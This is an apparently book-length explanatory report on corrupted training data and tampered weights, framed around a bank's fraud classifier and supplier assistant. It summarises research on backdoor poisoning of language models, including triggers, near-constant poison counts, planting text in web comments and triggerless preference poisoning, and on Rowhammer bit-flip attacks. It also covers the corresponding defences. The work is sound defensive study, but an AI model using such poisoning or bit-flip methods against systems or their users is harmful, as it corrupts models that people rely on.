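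Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved a related limit for label errors that are equally likely to be any of the wrong classes. With K classes, certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as the amount of data grows if the probability of a wrong label is below (K − 1)/K. This limit is 90% for ten digits, just above the 89% in the noisiest MNIST experiment, and 50% for the bank's two classes.

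An attacker can falsify far less than 50% of all labels and still falsify most of the labels for the cases they target. The bribed analyst who mislabelled 400 of 450 gift-card frauds falsified only 0.04% of the bank's labels, but "legitimate" became the usual label for that fraud. Collecting more data with the same false labels won't help. Rolnick and colleagues expressly assumed that errors come from a random process, not an adversary, so their results don't cover this case.

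### Why 250 documents can be enough

A *backdoor* is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger, such as a particular phrase, is present. In earlier experiments on language models, researchers assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this share is the right measure.

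The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model received about 20 *tokens* (words or fragments of words) per weight, an amount earlier research had found efficient. The researchers also trained versions of the two smallest models on half and twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text, and each poisoned document paired a trigger with gibberish. They trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

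The researchers tested each model by comparing the *perplexity* of the text it wrote with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable text is, so it is low for fluent text and high for nonsense. A rise of 50 when the trigger was present meant the text was noticeably degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 for models of every size tested.

The 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked about equally well on both. If an attacker had needed to poison 0.1% of the largest model's 260 billion tokens, they would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

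The attack failed with 100 documents, so the number needed for this behaviour was between 100 and 250. The researchers didn't narrow the range further.

The √n argument may explain why extra clean text didn't protect the larger models. Ordinary documents almost never contain the trigger, so they do little to counteract the poisoned documents, which all train the model toward the same response to it. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models need fewer examples to learn, which may offset any dilution.

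The researchers found the same pattern in *fine-tuning*, the further training that adapts a finished model to particular tasks. They trained an 8-billion-weight model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success if the number of poisoned examples stayed the same. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests and did about as well on standard tests as a model trained without poisoned examples.

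These results have important limits. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a more complex one might need more documents. The largest model tested was much smaller than today's leading systems. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether backdoors planted during initial training (*pretraining*) would survive the later training that makes a model helpful and safe. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The study is good evidence against assuming that a tiny percentage of corrupted data is safe, but it doesn't show that 250 documents would compromise a commercial assistant.

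### Poison without a trigger

Some attacks change a model's behavior on a whole subject or task, so users can encounter the effect without typing a special phrase. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) added ten poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones and fine-tuned 12 models with 2 billion to 32 billion weights on the mixture. The poisoned examples were meant to make a model insert something the attacker chose, such as a country or a year, whenever it did one kind of writing task.

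Each of the 12 models was tested with 16 versions of the attack. For poems written from a title, the most effective version for each model succeeded more than 70% of the time on 11 of the 12. The average success rate over all versions was 38.8%. Scores on three general tests differed from those of the original models by about one percentage point, and the planted content appeared in an average of 0.47% of answers to unrelated tasks.

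The 1% poison rate understates the attacker's advantage. The clean examples came from other tasks, so every example of the target task in the fine-tuning data was poisoned. The attack might be harder if the data also included clean examples of that task. A bank that fine-tuned its assistant on internal documents could face similar conditions, because ten false documents might be the only ones on a rarely discussed subject.

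Training data that contains false medical claims also contains a great deal of correct text that contradicts them. A 2025 study in *Nature Medicine* by Alber and colleagues simulated an attack that replaced 0.001% of a language model's training tokens, or one in 100,000, with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to produce harmful medical errors, yet they matched clean models on the usual medical benchmarks. The poisoned share was small, but about six times the share in Souly and colleagues' largest model. As with PoisonForge, general test scores alone did not reveal the harm.

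### Whether planted text reaches a model

In these experiments, researchers put the poison directly into the training data. A real attacker who plants text on the web has to get it past the programs that collect and filter web pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text planted in public comments would survive:

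chance of inclusion = chance that a page has comments × chance that the comment survives text extraction × chance that the page passes the filters

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%.

The first figure comes from a scan of 181,857 web pages. For the other two, the researchers replaced existing comments in stored copies of pages with their own text, without posting anything on live websites, then ran the copies through the tools used to build Dolma 3, an open dataset. They estimate that an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the training data, which they consider feasible with automation. Text in online advertisements almost never reached the training data because the stored pages didn't contain it.

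The true chance could be lower, since many websites block automated comments in ways that a stored page doesn't reveal. Other developers' filters may also give different results. Planting comments on 250 pages is also not equivalent to adding Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, because the comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, while the documents averaged 1,680 tokens. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of false claims. The kind of poison that worked reliably for Souly and colleagues might therefore not survive rewriting.

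Graf and colleagues trained models with up to 1.3 billion weights on data containing text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Citroën over Renault. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to statements favouring the chosen company. When 0.1% of the training tokens were poisoned, this figure rose by 19 percentage points in the largest model. After *instruction tuning*, which trains a model to follow requests, the difference from a clean model was only 2.6 points.

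Their results also suggest that the amount of poison matters more than its share. Each model received about 40 tokens per weight, so the number of poisoned tokens can be estimated:

| Model size (weights) | Poison rate | Poisoned tokens, estimated | Shift before instruction tuning | Shift after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points | 5.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 points | 1.5 points |
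| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 5.2 million | 18.7 points | 3.3 points |

Before instruction tuning, models trained on similar amounts of poisoned data shifted to a similar degree, even when the poison rates differed tenfold. This agrees with Souly and colleagues, although the comparison includes only a few models.

In Graf and colleagues' work on company preferences, instruction tuning removed more of the effect in larger models. That is encouraging, but it may not apply to backdoors. Souly and colleagues describe earlier research on whether backdoors survive later training as inconclusive. One study they cite found that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but it did not plant them during pretraining, so its result isn't directly comparable to Graf and colleagues'.

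### Damage to overall quality

Gibberish in the training data might also make a language model worse at ordinary text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this in models with 135 million to 1.3 billion weights. Their poison consisted of a trigger followed by random characters or French text, but they tested the models on clean text and ignored the trigger. For a poison rate ε, they defined the damage as

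Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of a matching clean model) − 1

and found that it roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ Cε^a, where C and a are constants for a given model and length of training.

A simple argument predicts that the exponent a is 2. Suppose training has brought the model to the point where its error is lowest. A small amount of poison moves the weights away from that point by a distance proportional to ε. Near a smooth minimum, error increases with the square of the distance, so the damage should increase with ε². Reducing the poison rate to a hundredth would then lower the damage to a ten-thousandth.

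The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time. An exponent below 2 means that small amounts of poison do more damage than expected from the simple argument. With an exponent of 1, for example, cutting the poison rate to a hundredth would cut the damage only to a hundredth.

Halder and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. Limiting their influence reduces the effect of poison but also discards some of that information. In one version of the model, the best compromise gives damage proportional to ε when clean data are plentiful, but to √ε when each feature has only a few clean records, which a single poisoned record can outweigh. The bank's rare kinds of payment could be fragile for the same reason. Halder and colleagues acknowledge that it is still a hypothesis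 that this mechanism explains the behaviour of real language models.

Their finding is compatible with that of Souly and colleagues because the two studies measure different things. Damage to overall quality depends on the share of poison, while the success of a backdoor depends mainly on the number of poisoned documents. A model learns to predict ordinary text from clean text, so adding more of it dilutes the general damage. But clean text never contains the backdoor's trigger, so the model learns almost nothing about the trigger from it, and adding more does little to weaken the backdoor.

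Halder and colleagues also used much higher poison rates than backdoor studies do, and they warn that their power law may not hold at very low rates. It is therefore not a reliable way to estimate how dangerous 250 documents are. A developer who saw no loss of overall quality would have no reason to conclude that the model was free of backdoors.

### Ordinary errors that help an attacker

Random errors in training data can leave a model accurate on ordinary inputs but easier to attack. Many large neural networks fit their training data perfectly, including the wrong labels, yet do well on new data, which researchers call *benign overfitting*. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) showed in *How benign is benign overfitting?* that it can be harmful when an attacker chooses the inputs.

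A model that memorises a mislabelled record may also give the wrong answer for inputs very close to that record. Ordinary inputs are seldom that close, so test accuracy barely drops. But an attacker can take a nearby input and change it slightly until it is close enough to be misclassified.

Sanyal and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a classifier that fits wrong training labels must be open to attack. Suppose the inputs form N equally common clusters, each containing a single true class and small enough that an attacker can move an input between any two points in it. If a fraction η of m training labels is wrong, each cluster contains ηm/N wrong labels on average, and the chance that it contains none is about e^(−ηm/N). With 1,000,000 payments, 100 clusters and a 0.1% error rate, each cluster contains ten wrong labels on average, and the chance that every cluster contains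 at least one is over 99%. Any classifier that fits all the labels would then be open to attack in every cluster.

Researchers gave random labels to some of the MNIST training images. As they increased the share of randomly labelled images, the network's errors on ordinary test images grew slowly, but its errors on deliberately altered images rose sharply. A smaller experiment helped to confirm that memorising wrong labels made the network more vulnerable. Most of the altered images that fooled it were close to mislabelled training examples, and far fewer attacks succeeded early in training, before it had memorised those labels.

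Adversarial training prevented some of this memorising. When 15% of the MNIST labels were random, an ordinary network fitted every label. An adversarially trained network misclassified 997 training examples, 994 of which had random labels, but it still fitted most of the roughly 9,000 random labels. Adversarial training also kept networks from fitting some rare examples with correct labels. At the bank, this might mean that the model blocks more payments that are unusual but legitimate.

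Later theory supports the link between fitting noisy labels and vulnerability to attacks, with some limits. In *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, Paleka and Sanyal (2022) proved a version of the result that doesn't require the data to form neat clusters. However, they roughly calculated that their result would need about 10⁷⁸⁴ training examples to explain an effect that experiments had found with 50,000. The way neural networks learn must therefore account for much of the vulnerability. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) also found that fitting noise can greatly increase the risk from attacks, even when the true relationship being learned is robust.

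Paleka and Sanyal proved that uniformly random errors can create nearly as much of this vulnerability as the same number of false labels chosen to do the most harm, given slightly more data and a slightly stronger attacker. This is compatible with the √n argument because the harm is of a different kind. Random errors are spread over all kinds of input, so their effects on average accuracy largely cancel, but they can also leave a pocket of wrong answers near almost any input an attacker starts from. In Paleka and Sanyal's experiments, human labellers' mistakes did less harm than uniformly random errors at the same rate, perhaps because people tend to mislabel cases that are already ambiguous.

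The bank can't assume that its classifier has the same weakness. These experiments used images, in which an attacker could change every pixel a little, while a fraudster controls only some details of a payment. The classifier also may not memorise its training data. The bank can check this by flipping some labels in a copy of the data, retraining the classifier on that copy, and seeing whether it reproduces the flipped labels. If it does, correcting accidental labelling mistakes may also make the classifier harder to attack.

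### A test for the bank

The bank can measure its own exposure by damaging copies of its training data on purpose and retraining the classifier on them. It should keep these copies and the resulting models away from live systems. The test could go as follows:

1. Set aside a general test set of 100,000 payments and a separate set of 300 past gift-card frauds. Check the labels in both, and don't corrupt them.
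2. Retrain on the undamaged data five times with different random settings. The differences between these runs show how much results vary by chance.
3. Change the labels of 400 randomly chosen frauds to "legitimate" and retrain, again five times with a new random choice each time.
4. Starting again from the undamaged data, change the labels of 400 gift-card frauds to "legitimate" and retrain five times.
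5. For every model, report overall accuracy, the share of all frauds missed and the share of gift-card frauds missed.

Steps 3 and 4 change the same number of labels in the same direction, so any difference in results beyond chance comes from which frauds they affect. The bank should also flip 400 labels chosen from all payments, which is closer to what a faulty script might do. Most of these will be legitimate payments relabeled as fraud, so the bank should also count false alarms in this run.

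The average results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Training data | Overall accuracy | All frauds missed | Gift-card frauds missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 99.50% | 200 of 1,000 | 60 of 300 |
| 400 random frauds relabelled | 99.49% | 206 of 1,000 | 63 of 300 |
| 400 gift-card frauds relabelled | 99.47% | 232 of 1,000 | 270 of 300 |

Targeted corruption lowers overall accuracy by only 0.03 percentage points, which the bank could easily mistake for normal weekly variation. Yet the classifier now misses 90% of gift-card frauds, up from 20%. Averaging the two results would hide this increase, so the bank should report them separately and set a limit for each.

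The bank should then repeat the targeted test with 25, 50, 100 and 200 changed labels to find out where the damage begins. It should record the number of changed labels as well as the percentage, because a larger training set may not make an attack any harder. If the share of missed gift-card frauds passes the bank's limit at 100 labels, and a contractor can relabel 500 records a week, the bank's current controls are too weak. An attacker who chose the records more cleverly might need fewer than 100, so the bank shouldn't treat 99 as safe.

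To test for the weakness that Sanyal and colleagues found, the bank can take frauds that each model catches and ask its security testers to change only the details a customer controls, such as the amount and time. If more of these altered frauds get past the models trained on data with random labelling errors than past those trained on undamaged data, ordinary labelling mistakes are helping attackers too.

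The bank can't retrain the assistant's underlying language model, which belongs to the supplier. If the bank does its own fine-tuning, it can run a similar test by planting a harmless behaviour, such as adding a particular word to answers on one subject. It has to ask the supplier for test results on the original training. These should include tests for planted behaviour and for false answers on specific subjects, because a model with either problem can still have a good average score.

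## Limiting the harm from corrupted training data

Suppose the bank's test shows that 100 false labels can hide gift-card fraud from the classifier. Tighter access controls will make such labels rarer, but some may still get through. The bank can limit the harm with defences before, during and after training. Each relies on an assumption about the corruption:

| Defence | What it assumes |
|---|---|
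| Filtering the data | Bad records look different from good ones |
| Robust statistics | Bad records are a minority, and the harmful ones are extreme |
| Partition and vote | Bad records are few, whatever they look like |
| Retraining on clean data | The harm fades, and the bank has data it can trust |
| Testing the finished model | The harm leaves a trace in the model's weights or outputs |

Honest errors may break one of these assumptions by chance, but an attacker who knows which defence the bank uses can break that defence's assumption on purpose.

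The defences also need different kinds of access. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes defences after training as relying on the model's weights and a small set of clean data. A bank that can only send questions to a supplier's model has fewer options.

### Filtering when poison is rare

A filter scores each record and sets aside the suspicious ones. Vassilev and colleagues describe an early method that adds each record to the training set individually and rejects it if the model's accuracy falls. Checking 1,000,000 transactions this way could require retraining the model 1,000,000 times. Later filters look for records that are unusual or that cluster together.

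Suppose the supplier of the assistant's language model collects 10,000,000 documents, 250 of them poisoned, the number that was enough in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. The supplier's filter catches 90% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones.

| | Flagged | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 225 | 25 | 250 |
| Clean | about 100,000 | about 9,900,000 | 9,999,750 |

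Only about one flagged document in 445 is poisoned, because clean documents outnumber poisoned ones by 40,000 to one. One person spending a minute on each flagged document would need about 1,670 hours, most of a working year, to check them all. After reading hundreds of harmless documents, the reviewer might not recognise a poisoned one.

A better catch rate would barely help. Even if the filter caught all 250 poisoned documents, only about one in 400 flagged documents would be poisoned. Reducing false alarms from 1% to 0.01% would help much more. The filter would then flag about 1,000 clean documents, and 18% of all flagged documents would be poisoned.

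The supplier could skip the review and delete everything the filter flags. Losing 1% of the text would probably have little effect on average performance, but the deleted documents wouldn't be a random sample. If the collection has only 5,000 Icelandic documents and the filter flags 40% of them as unusual, the model loses 2,000 of its few examples of that language.

The 25 poisoned documents that remain might do no harm, since 100 were too few to plant the backdoor in Souly and colleagues' main experiment. But an attacker who expects the filter can insert 2,500 documents, of which about 250 would remain. An attacker who knows how the filter works may also be able to write documents it doesn't flag.

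In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested two filters on fine-tuning data, one that looked for unusual word frequencies and one that used a language model as a judge. Both removed every example of a known attack with an obvious trigger. The researchers then tried an attack whose examples look like ordinary short answers but make the trained model favour a chosen person, country or religion. Neither filter caught more than 5.8% of these examples, even when the judge had a full description of the attack. The basic versions of the filters wrongly flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of clean data, so a flag was almost no evidence that an example was poisoned.

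This attack needs much more access than planting 250 web pages. In the main experiments every training example was poisoned, and in further tests success depended on the poisoned share of the data, not the number of poisoned examples. The threat therefore comes mainly from someone who supplies much of a fine-tuning dataset. Draganov and colleagues didn't test whether human reviewers would notice the poisoning.

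Filters catch accidental errors, such as garbled pages and impossible amounts, more reliably than deliberate poison, because nobody designed those errors to look normal. Poison can be impossible to identify from the data alone. Vassilev and colleagues cite work by Khaddaj and colleagues showing that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data. For example, if every payment to one shop is labeled "legitimate", the shop may be honest or somebody may have planted the pattern.

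### Robust statistics

The bank can limit how much any one record affects the result, without deciding which records are bad. The values 9, 10, 10, 11 and 1,000 have a mean of 208 and a median of 10. A single extreme value can shift the mean by any amount, but the median stays within the range of the uncorrupted values as long as they are the majority. If the uncorrupted values are 9, 10 and 11, adding two corrupted values of 1,000 moves the median only from 10 to 11. If three of the five values are corrupted to 1,000, the median becomes 1,000.

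Ordinary training resembles taking a mean, because it averages the changes that individual records would make to the model's weights. A robust version could use the median change or leave out the most extreme ones. A related method, the *trimmed loss*, works in rounds. The bank trains a model, measures its error on every record, leaves out the 1% with the largest errors, and trains again on the rest. This can remove at most 10,000 bad records from 1,000,000 transactions, and only if their errors are the largest.

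A median tolerates any number of bad values below half, but training is less forgiving. A model has many weights, and small shifts can add up. If an attacker moves each of d weights by a small amount δ, the model as a whole moves by

δ × √d.

If each of a million weights shifts by 0.001, the Euclidean distance is 1, a thousand times the shift in any single weight.

Correct labels must also be the majority within each kind of case. After the bribed analyst's 400 false labels, the 50 gift-card frauds with correct labels would have the largest errors, so trimming could remove them and keep the falsely labelled cases. Vassilev and colleagues call such targeted attacks notoriously hard to defend against, and cite a proof by Jagielski and colleagues that any defence against attacks on a subgroup has limits.

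Robust statistics work well against accidents that produce extreme values, such as an amount recorded with several extra zeros. They have also been used against attackers. Vassilev and colleagues describe how Rubinstein and colleagues protected a system for detecting unusual network traffic by replacing the variance, which a few extreme values can inflate, with a measure based on medians. Robust methods are less accurate on rare valid records, since they may ignore the bank's largest genuine frauds first.

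Results for language models are discouraging. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) reports an experiment in which 100 poisoned examples in a training set of 10,000 taught a model to refuse certain requests. Removing the half of the training set with the largest errors eliminated only 48% of the poisoned examples, about as many as removing half at random would have. The paper suggests that the poisoned examples didn't produce large errors because the model could already refuse requests.

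Draganov and colleagues also tested SPECTRE, a filter based on robust statistics. After filtering, GPT-4.1 Mini named the attacker's choice as its favourite in 36% to 82% of answers, depending on the target. When they instead removed a random tenth of the data, the range was 36% to 78%.

### Partition and vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, offer a guarantee that doesn't depend on what the bad records look like. Their method has three steps:

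1. Divide the training records into k separate groups, using a fixed rule that looks only at the record itself. Adding or deleting one record then can't move any other record to a different group.
2. Train one model on each group, with a procedure that always produces the same model from the same records.
3. Give each new case to all k models and choose the answer with the most votes.

An attacker who inserts or deletes one record changes one group, and therefore at most one model and one vote. In the worst case that vote moves from the leading answer to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. The answer is therefore certain to survive

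(lead − t) ÷ 2

insertions or deletions, rounded down, where t is 0 if a tie would go to the leader and 1 if it would go to the runner-up.

Suppose 160 of the bank's models call a payment fraudulent and 70 call it legitimate. After 44 insertions, the vote is at worst 116 to 114, and "fraud" still wins. After 45, the vote could be tied at 115 to 115. The "fraud" result is therefore guaranteed to survive up to 44 insertions, or 45 if ties go to "fraud".

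Altering a record counts as two changes, because it amounts to deleting the old version and inserting a new one, possibly in another group. The same vote therefore withstands only 22 altered records. Levine and Feizi's second version, designed for attacks that change only labels, ignores the label when assigning records to groups. A changed label affects only one model, so a lead of 160 to 70 withstands 44 changed labels.

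To withstand 250 inserted examples, the top answer must lead by 500 votes, or by 501 if ties go against it. That requires at least 500 models, even if they all agree. If the attacker alters 250 existing examples instead, the required lead is about 1,000.

Using more models leaves less training data for each. Levine and Feizi measured how much this reduces performance on MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10's everyday objects. The last column shows how many insertions or deletions the method could withstand while guaranteeing correct answers on at least half of the test images.

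| Dataset | Models | Training images per model | Accuracy without attack | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 44.52% | None |

A model can learn to recognize digits from a few dozen examples. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 models to 250 reduced both accuracy and protection, because weaker models disagree more and the winning label's lead shrinks. The version that protects against changed labels did far better. With 1,000 models, it reached 89.02% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and withstood 392 changed labels, because every model could first learn general visual features from all the images without their labels. This works only if the images are trustworthy.

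That version might suit the bank, which has more reason to trust its payment records than its labels. But protecting against 400 changed labels would take at least 800 models. Each would train on 1,250 transactions, about 12 of them fraudulent. The 450 gift-card frauds would average about one for every two models, so most models would probably vote "legitimate" on such frauds even without an attack. The method guarantees that corruption won't change the vote, even if the vote was already wrong.

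The guarantee also covers accidental errors, because the proof depends only on the number of changed records. However, there may be far more accidental errors than the guarantee allows. Confident learning estimated that about 1,190 of the bank's labels were wrong, and a guarantee against that many changed labels would require a lead of about 2,380 votes. Voting can still average out some random mistakes beyond the guaranteed number.

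The method needn't make training slower. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) split a set of 1.28 million images into groups and trained a smaller model on each. Training 16 of these models took 2.9 hours in total, versus 5.3 hours for a single large model. But classifying 50,000 images took 119.4 seconds instead of 14.8, and 16 models can withstand at most eight insertions.

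Wang and Feizi also propose calculating how many models a dataset can support by dividing its size by the number of examples a model needs to learn the task. If the bank's classifier needs 20,000 transactions, the bank can use about 50 models and withstand at most 25 insertions.

Splitting the training data among many models is impractical for large language models. Souly and colleagues trained their largest model, with 13 billion weights, on 260 billion tokens. Dividing those tokens among 500 models would leave 520 million for each, which at 20 tokens per weight is enough for only 26 million weights. Five hundred models of that size would make a very poor assistant, and larger ones would have too little text to learn from. The developer would also have to run all 500 to produce each token of an answer.

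Later work has improved the guarantee but not removed this problem. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets larger guarantees by using each record in several models in a controlled way. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on how much poison any method can tolerate. If the conjecture is true and the models learn as efficiently as possible from their data, partition-and-vote methods are already within a constant factor of that limit.

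Wang and Feizi mention a variant that groups data by when they were collected. This would suit the bank's weekly batches. If a contractor falsified labels for three weeks, only the models trained on data from those weeks would be affected.

### Rewriting and retraining

Developers of language models have turned to methods that need less compute but come without a guarantee. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes using a language model to rewrite every example before fine-tuning, in the hope of destroying the trigger while keeping the meaning. It reports that this works against backdoors and some poison without triggers.

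Draganov and colleagues tested a similar defence against their own attack. Rewriting reduced how often GPT-4.1 Mini named Ronald Reagan as its favourite from 78% to 24%, but the rate for the United Kingdom rose from 36% to 52%. Models trained on clean data almost never gave these answers. Rewriting therefore helps most when the harm depends on exact wording. It may fix accidental formatting faults, but it left most false claims intact in Graf and colleagues' tests, and the rewriting model can add new mistakes.

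Another approach is to continue training on clean data after the poison has done its work. Souly and colleagues tried this at several stages:

- Continued pretraining on clean text, which gradually weakened the English-to-German backdoor, worked at different speeds depending on how the researchers had mixed in the poison.
- When they fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight model on poisoned examples first and then on up to 100,000 clean ones, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero.
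- For a backdoor that made GPT-3.5 Turbo answer in German, at least 100 examples of German questions with English answers were enough to reduce the success rate to below 30%. Similar training brought it almost to zero in a smaller model.

The last result is the most dramatic, but its corrective examples targeted exactly the behaviour the researchers had planted. A defender who doesn't know what the backdoor does can't choose examples as well. These results also don't cover the full training commercial assistants receive.

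Other attacks are designed to survive fine-tuning. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes backdoors that stayed highly active after further fine-tuning on other datasets. It also lists an attack in which the backdoor emerges only once the user fine-tunes the model, so the bank's own training could activate it.

Retraining on clean data can also correct accidental errors, if the new data are right where the old data were wrong. But retraining on a narrow set of clean examples can damage a model's other abilities. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,000 unpoisoned examples, its score on a test of easy science questions fell from 95% to 50%, partly because it stopped answering in the required multiple-choice format. The bank avoids this problem because it trains its classifier from scratch every week and can leave out records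 it knows are bad.

### Testing a finished model for backdoors

A backdoored model behaves normally until someone uses the trigger, so the bank needs tests that look for indirect signs of a backdoor. These tests don't change the model, so they don't reduce its accuracy, but false alarms can lead the bank to reject a good model. They also do little to catch accidental errors in the training data, which have no trigger.

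Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner has a model generate text without giving it a question, then searches the output for memorised fragments of poisoned training examples. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed response, and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%, at 95% confidence.

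The scanner is weaker when the trigger isn't a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind it on a model whose backdoor responded to an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise. Of 512 freely written outputs, only one was related to the backdoor.

Other scanners examine the model's weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that compares how fine-tuning changed a suspect model with how it changed clean ones. At first it wrongly flagged two of six clean models because their training had adjusted the weights in smaller steps. After a correction for this, it flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in that test. Attempts to camouflage the backdoor didn't lower its score, but none of them changed the layers where the signal was strongest. An attacker who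 knew how the detector worked might target those layers.

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports a small test of another scanner. The scanner identified all three backdoored models but also marked all five clean ones "suspicious", so a buyer who rejected every flagged model would have had none left to use.

If the bank can't inspect the weights, it can still query the model repeatedly. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested six models by feeding each one's output back to it as the next input. The method found a trigger in 2.16% of rounds and raised a false alarm in 0.17% of rounds on clean models. If rounds were independent, the bank would need about 137 of them for a 95% chance of finding such a backdoor. Over that many rounds, a clean model would have about a 21% chance of at least one false alarm. The 2.16% is an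 average, and results varied widely between models, with no trigger found in one of the six.

Draganov and colleagues tried several ways of auditing models trained on their poisoned data. Direct questions, such as what the model's favourite thing was, raised suspicion in every test of the simple version of the attack, but also in 30% of tests of a clean model. Direct questions worked much less well when the same kind of preference appeared only in response to a trigger. An automated auditing tool could hardly distinguish either version from the clean model. The researchers recommend combining records of where data came from with checks on whole datasets and on the finished model, including its internal workings.

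## Protecting model weights from faults and tampering

Testing a finished model is useful only if the system later runs with the same weights. The weights can change after the test because a chip fails or somebody alters them. In both cases, the smallest possible change is one bit flipping from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, so bit flips allow an unusually direct comparison between accidents and attacks.

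### What one flipped bit does

Many models store their weights as *floating-point* numbers, a binary version of scientific notation. In a common 16-bit format, one bit gives the sign, five give an exponent e and ten give a fraction m. Apart from a few special values,

weight = ± 2^(e − 15) × (1 + m ÷ 1,024).

The weight 0.03125 is 2⁻⁵, so its exponent e is 10 (01010 in binary) and its fraction is zero. Flipping either of two bits gives:

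| | Sign | Exponent | Fraction | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 01010 | 0000000000 | 0.03125 |
| Lowest fraction bit flipped | 0 | 01010 | 0000000001 | 0.03128 |
| Highest exponent bit flipped | 0 | 11010 | 0000000000 | 2,048 |

The low flip changes the weight by 0.1%, which hardly matters. The high flip adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A network adds up many products of weights and inputs, and one product that large can dominate the sum. Most weights in a typical network lie between −1 and 1, so their highest exponent bit is 0, and flipping it to 1 causes this kind of damage.

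Some models instead store weights as 8-bit whole numbers from −128 to 127, with a shared scale factor. The worst single-bit flip then moves a weight by 128 steps, which is a large change but stays within the format's range.

### Random flips and chosen flips

*Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) compared random and chosen bit flips in ResNet-18, an image classifier whose 8-bit weights total 93 million bits. Flipping 100 random bits reduced its accuracy by less than one percentage point. Flipping 13 chosen bits reduced it from 69.8% to 0.1%, the accuracy of random guessing among 1,000 classes. Reducing ResNet-50, a larger network with 204 million bits of weights, to that level took only 11 chosen flips.

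The researchers chose the flips one at a time, looking for the bit that would raise the network's error most. The layer also mattered. In another classifier, 20 chosen flips in the first layer reduced accuracy to 10%, while 20 in the last layer left it at 85%, because an early error grows as it passes through later layers.

This attack required full access to the weights and a few hundred sample images, but not the training data. The experiments also assumed that an attacker could flip any bit. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) examines attacks when only some memory cells can flip. In the least vulnerable memory it considers, neither Rakin and colleagues' search nor two related methods reduced any network to chance accuracy. A new attack that doesn't require knowledge of the weights reduced networks to chance accuracy in up to 84%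 of runs.

A network's tolerance of random bit flips also depends on its number format. Rakin and colleagues found that flipping the highest exponent bit of one randomly chosen weight was enough to ruin a floating-point version of ResNet-18. In a 32-bit format, about one random flip in 32 would hit such a bit. The bank therefore shouldn't assume that its classifier would still work after 100 accidental flips just because an 8-bit network did.

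### The demonstration on graphics-card memory

Attackers can flip bits in some memory chips without write access to them. In a *Rowhammer* attack, a program reads certain rows of memory cells so often that cells in nearby rows leak charge and change value. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first demonstration of this attack on a separate graphics card, or GPU, the kind of processor that runs most large models.

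Researchers produced eight bit flips in an NVIDIA A6000 GPU and used four of them against five image classifiers with 16-bit weights. Two flips fell on the highest exponent bit, and each reduced the classifiers' average accuracy from 71.3% to about 0.1%. The other two fell on fraction bits and lowered the average by only 0.02 percentage points. The method and networks were the same, so the difference comes from which bit flipped.

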